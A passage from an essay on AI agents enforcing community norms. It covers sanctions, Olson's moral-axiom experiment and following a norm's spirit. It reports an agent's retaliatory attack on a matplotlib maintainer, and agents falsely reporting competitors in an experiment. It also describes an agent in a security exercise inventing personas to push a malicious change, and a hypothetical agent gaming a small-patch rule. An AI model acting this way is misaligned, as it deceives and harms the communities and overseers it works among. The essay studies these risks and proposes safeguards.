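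Ordinary people can also restrain a government by refusing to carry out its orders. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a government that tells private employers to fire workers who oppose decrees that no legislature has approved. Courts are slow and may be unwilling to act, so preventing the firings depends largely on whether employers refuse, and on whether they expect other employers to approve of their refusal. An agent that managed staff and obeyed any official-looking request would remove this restraint.

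They don't want an agent to act on its own political views, for instance by pressing suppliers to abandon a political party. But the boundary varies between communities. In one of their scenarios, a salesperson's emails include insults about a racial group. One community might want the agent to treat this as a sign that the supplier doesn't respect anti-discrimination law. Another might consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business, and a third might reject any supplier whose staff make personal attacks. An agent that punished the supplier without knowing which of these communities it was in would be imposing a norm of its own choosing.

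Punishment by agents could also magnify mistakes. Suppose each of the company's 50 customers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it ignored a court order. If they judge independently, about five leave and the company survives. If all 50 use copies of one model that sees the same evidence, there is a 10% chance that they all leave at once. Some agents will also make accusations in bad faith. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, marketing agents reported competitors that had done nothing wrong.

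MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh is also a warning about agents enforcing norms, because the agent presented it as a protest against prejudice. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish third-party punishment, which targets what the group has classified as wrong, from retaliation, which relies on the retaliator's own sense of right and wrong. By their definition the attack was retaliation, because matplotlib's rules required Shambaugh to close the patch. An agent shouldn't punish anyone if it can't distinguish its own grievances from what the group considers wrong.

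Leibo and colleagues are more cautious about AI sanctioning people, although they note that mild sanctions are already common. A chatbot expresses disapproval when it refuses a request or tells a user that a plan to bully a friend is wrong. They see good uses for this. An artificial teacher might need to correct disruptive children, and a companion chatbot that says nothing about a user's extremist jokes may teach him that such jokes are acceptable.

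Leibo and colleagues worry about who would decide what AI systems discourage. A government could require every language model to rebuke impolite speech, which they describe as "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy. They also present the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's opposing case that an elected government may legitimately try to change norms, as campaigns against smoking do, provided nobody ends up worse off. The objection to mandatory politeness still seems strong, because such a law would apply to private conversations and couldn't exempt people who would rather be rude. At a minimum, Leibo and colleagues want a robust process for deciding what AI systems sanction.

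The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because declining to buy from a company intrudes much less than correcting how people talk. An agent could withhold business only when a court or another recognised body has ruled against a supplier, and tell the supplier why so that it can correct any error. That would preserve some of the deterrent in the court-order example, although a retailer that couldn't do without the supplier would probably overrule its agent. Without such a ruling, as with most breaches of a software project's norms, the agent could report what it saw to a maintainer and let people decide whether to express disapproval.

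### Unjust norms

When agents enforce norms, it matters more that the norms are good. In the earlier example of a workplace that expects women to do the thankless office work, an agent that enforced this norm would penalize women who refused.

Smith's impartial spectator offers some protection, because it considers whether conduct deserves blame rather than whether people blame it. If the workplace claims to treat everyone equally but doesn't, the spectator would notice. But Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell have the spectator judge conduct by the community's own standards, so it can expose hypocrisy much more easily than sincere injustice, and it would not condemn honour killing in a community that openly believed in it.

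The computer scientist Taylor Olson would therefore give agents some principles that no community can overrule. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) argues that an agent that learns all its norms from other people is right only by luck. Olson borrows a philosopher's story about Gullible Joe, who believes whatever he hears. Joe's friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if it were, Joe wouldn't know it, because he would have believed his friends either way. Similarly, an agent whose teachers happen to oppose violence would have learned to approve of it from different teachers. Joe could check his belief by examining the moon, but Olson holds that no observation can reveal what ought to be done. The agent needs moral starting points, which Olson calls axioms.

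Olson's system has seven axioms. Six forbid harming others, lying, breaking agreements, acting unfairly, restricting people's freedom and cutting them off from resources they need. The seventh requires helping others. When somebody says that one should hit people, the system infers that hitting is forbidden because it is a way of harming. It records the speaker's belief but doesn't adopt it. If no axiom applies, it accepts the local view, so it can still learn that people in some town slurp their soup from the bowl.

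Olson tested the system by adapting a questionnaire that psychologists use to find out whether people distinguish morality from convention. Even young children tend to say that a boy may enter the girls' bathroom if someone in authority permits it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the authority says. Olson built an "Inverted World" in which everyone teaches the opposite of the usual rules, so that hitting people and talking back to teachers are both duties. In that world, a system should accept the inverted conventions but reject the inverted morals.

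| What the system should do | Number of rules | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject teaching that breaks a moral prohibition | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Reject teaching that breaks the duty to help | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Learn the local conventions | 75 | 75 | 74 |

The axioms worked as Olson intended for prohibitions and barely interfered with learning conventions. The system wrongly rejected only one convention, about talking back to teachers, which it treated as a form of harm.

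The system almost always failed on duties to help. In its logic, a ban on all harm forbids every particular way of harming, but a general duty to help doesn't make every particular act of help compulsory, so the system couldn't deduce that it should help an injured person. An agent like this would reject a community's cruel norms but would still learn indifference if the community was callous. Olson suggests adding more specific duties, such as helping anyone who is unconscious.

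The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how well it would handle real injustice. Olson chose the axioms and, where earlier studies disagreed about whether a rule was moral or conventional, labelled it to match the axioms. The system also relied on 120 facts and 20 rules of inference that Olson added to its general knowledge, including a rule that banishing someone for a disability is discrimination. Real injustices are seldom as obvious as an order to hit people. A request that Anna take the minutes breaks no axiom. To object, an agent would have to notice that most such requests go to women and count this as unfair. A language model could probably make that connection without a special rule, but its ideas about fairness come from people's writing, and Olson wants to avoid depending on that kind of luck.

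Someone also has to write the axioms. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) raises the objection that this only gives the programmers a higher status than everyone else who tries to teach the agent. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. That seems right about the principles themselves, since few people defend harm in general, but people still disagree about what counts as harm. Olson concedes that under a strict ban on harm, a surgeon would be rebuked for cutting people to cure them.

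In practice, most people will encounter limits that companies and governments have set. Leibo and colleagues envisage a system in which the provider of the underlying model is responsible for fundamental safety, ethics and legality, and communities decide the rest. They give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The provider could forbid this, but it would then be controlling what a community may say, and Leibo and colleagues doubt that any single policy fits all such cases. The law settles some of them. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. But laws can be unjust, and a company's limits apply to millions of people who had no vote on them.

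These limits are better at preventing atrocities than at correcting ordinary unfairness. Coggins and Steinert have argued that robots which comply with norms could lock in outdated or oppressive practices and so resist social change. Arnold and Scheutz reply in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023) that people who try to change norms often rely on other norms to do it. For example, the women in the office could appeal to the company's stated commitment to equality. An agent could help by showing the manager how the thankless tasks have been divided, or by proposing a rota. But if people are to keep the power to decide their norms, it shouldn't run its own campaign.

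### Following the spirit of a norm

An agent can also go wrong by following a good norm too literally. Arnold and Scheutz mention a shopper in a queue for twelve items or fewer who has twelve giant cases of bottles and cleaning goods. He hasn't broken the rule, but everyone behind him is annoyed. They also describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited for the light at a crossing and blocked the ramp a wheelchair user needed to get off the road. Both the shopper and the robot miss the norm's spirit, meaning the purpose and unstated assumptions people use to apply it in unexpected circumstances.

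Suppose a software project asks for small patches. An agent with a 2,000-line change could divide it into 100 patches of 20 lines each. Every patch would comply, but the maintainers wanted small patches to save time, and they would now have 100 to read.

A record of sanctions is a poor guide to a norm's spirit. People who follow a rule too literally tend to get eye rolls and lose others' trust, but they seldom get a formal penalty that an agent could learn from. The record also doesn't give reasons or cover tricks nobody has tried yet. Arnold and Scheutz ask how many examples a system would need to learn what "wait for your turn" requires, and recommend combining learning from examples with explicit reasoning about what norms are for.

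They were writing mainly about robots, before today's agents existed. A current language model could easily explain what is wrong with the 100 patches if asked, but an agent whose developer rewards it for each accepted patch may never consider the question.

Reasoning about a norm's purpose also gives an agent excuses for breaking it. MJ Rathbun could have reasoned that matplotlib requires human review to keep out bad code, that its own code was good, and that accepting the code was therefore within the spirit of the rule. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 1957 study by Gresham Sykes and David Matza of how delinquents justify themselves, for instance by claiming that nobody was hurt or that they served a higher cause. People could use the same arguments to talk an agent into breaking a norm. Arnold and Scheutz propose restricting what a system may reason about, so that a grocery store's robot doesn't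 interpret medical rules.

Another safeguard would be for an agent to ask a community member first when it thinks the spirit of a norm excuses it from a rule. It could still act without asking when the spirit demands more of it than the letter does, as with the 100 patches. Asking first would be a bad policy for a robot in an emergency, since paramedics shouldn't stop to ask whether they may talk in a library, but a bug fix can nearly always wait for an answer.

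### Fitting in as a disguise

The skills that make an agent a good member of a community would also help it pose as a trusted member while deceiving the others. *Reading the Room* warns that agents able to pick up unspoken conventions could make "deceptive conformity, manipulation, or unauthorized social engineering" easier in online groups. In the British security exercise, the agent invented people to persuade maintainers to accept a malicious change, but it failed at least once because a maintainer refused. A more competent agent might first have submitted several useful patches, answered other people's questions and studied how trusted contributors wrote.

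Clumsiness has so far helped communities notice agents. For example, Wikipedia's volunteers recognised TomWikiAssist by its prose. As agents' normative competence improves, such clues will disappear, and unless compliance improves too, communities will find it harder to detect the agents they most need to exclude. A developer who can improve only competence or compliance should therefore choose compliance. An awkward agent that is honest about what it is wastes some of the maintainers' time, but they can correct it or turn it away.

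*Reading the Room* calls for transparency and human oversight alongside further research. Certificates could provide some of the transparency, but a dishonest operator would pass its agent off as a person without one. A community could prevent this by asking everyone to prove who they are, but that would hurt contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous. It could also rely less on manners as evidence of good faith. If a project has two people review every change from a newcomer, however courteous, someone submitting a malicious patch has to get it past reviewers who know the code, as well as gain their trust.
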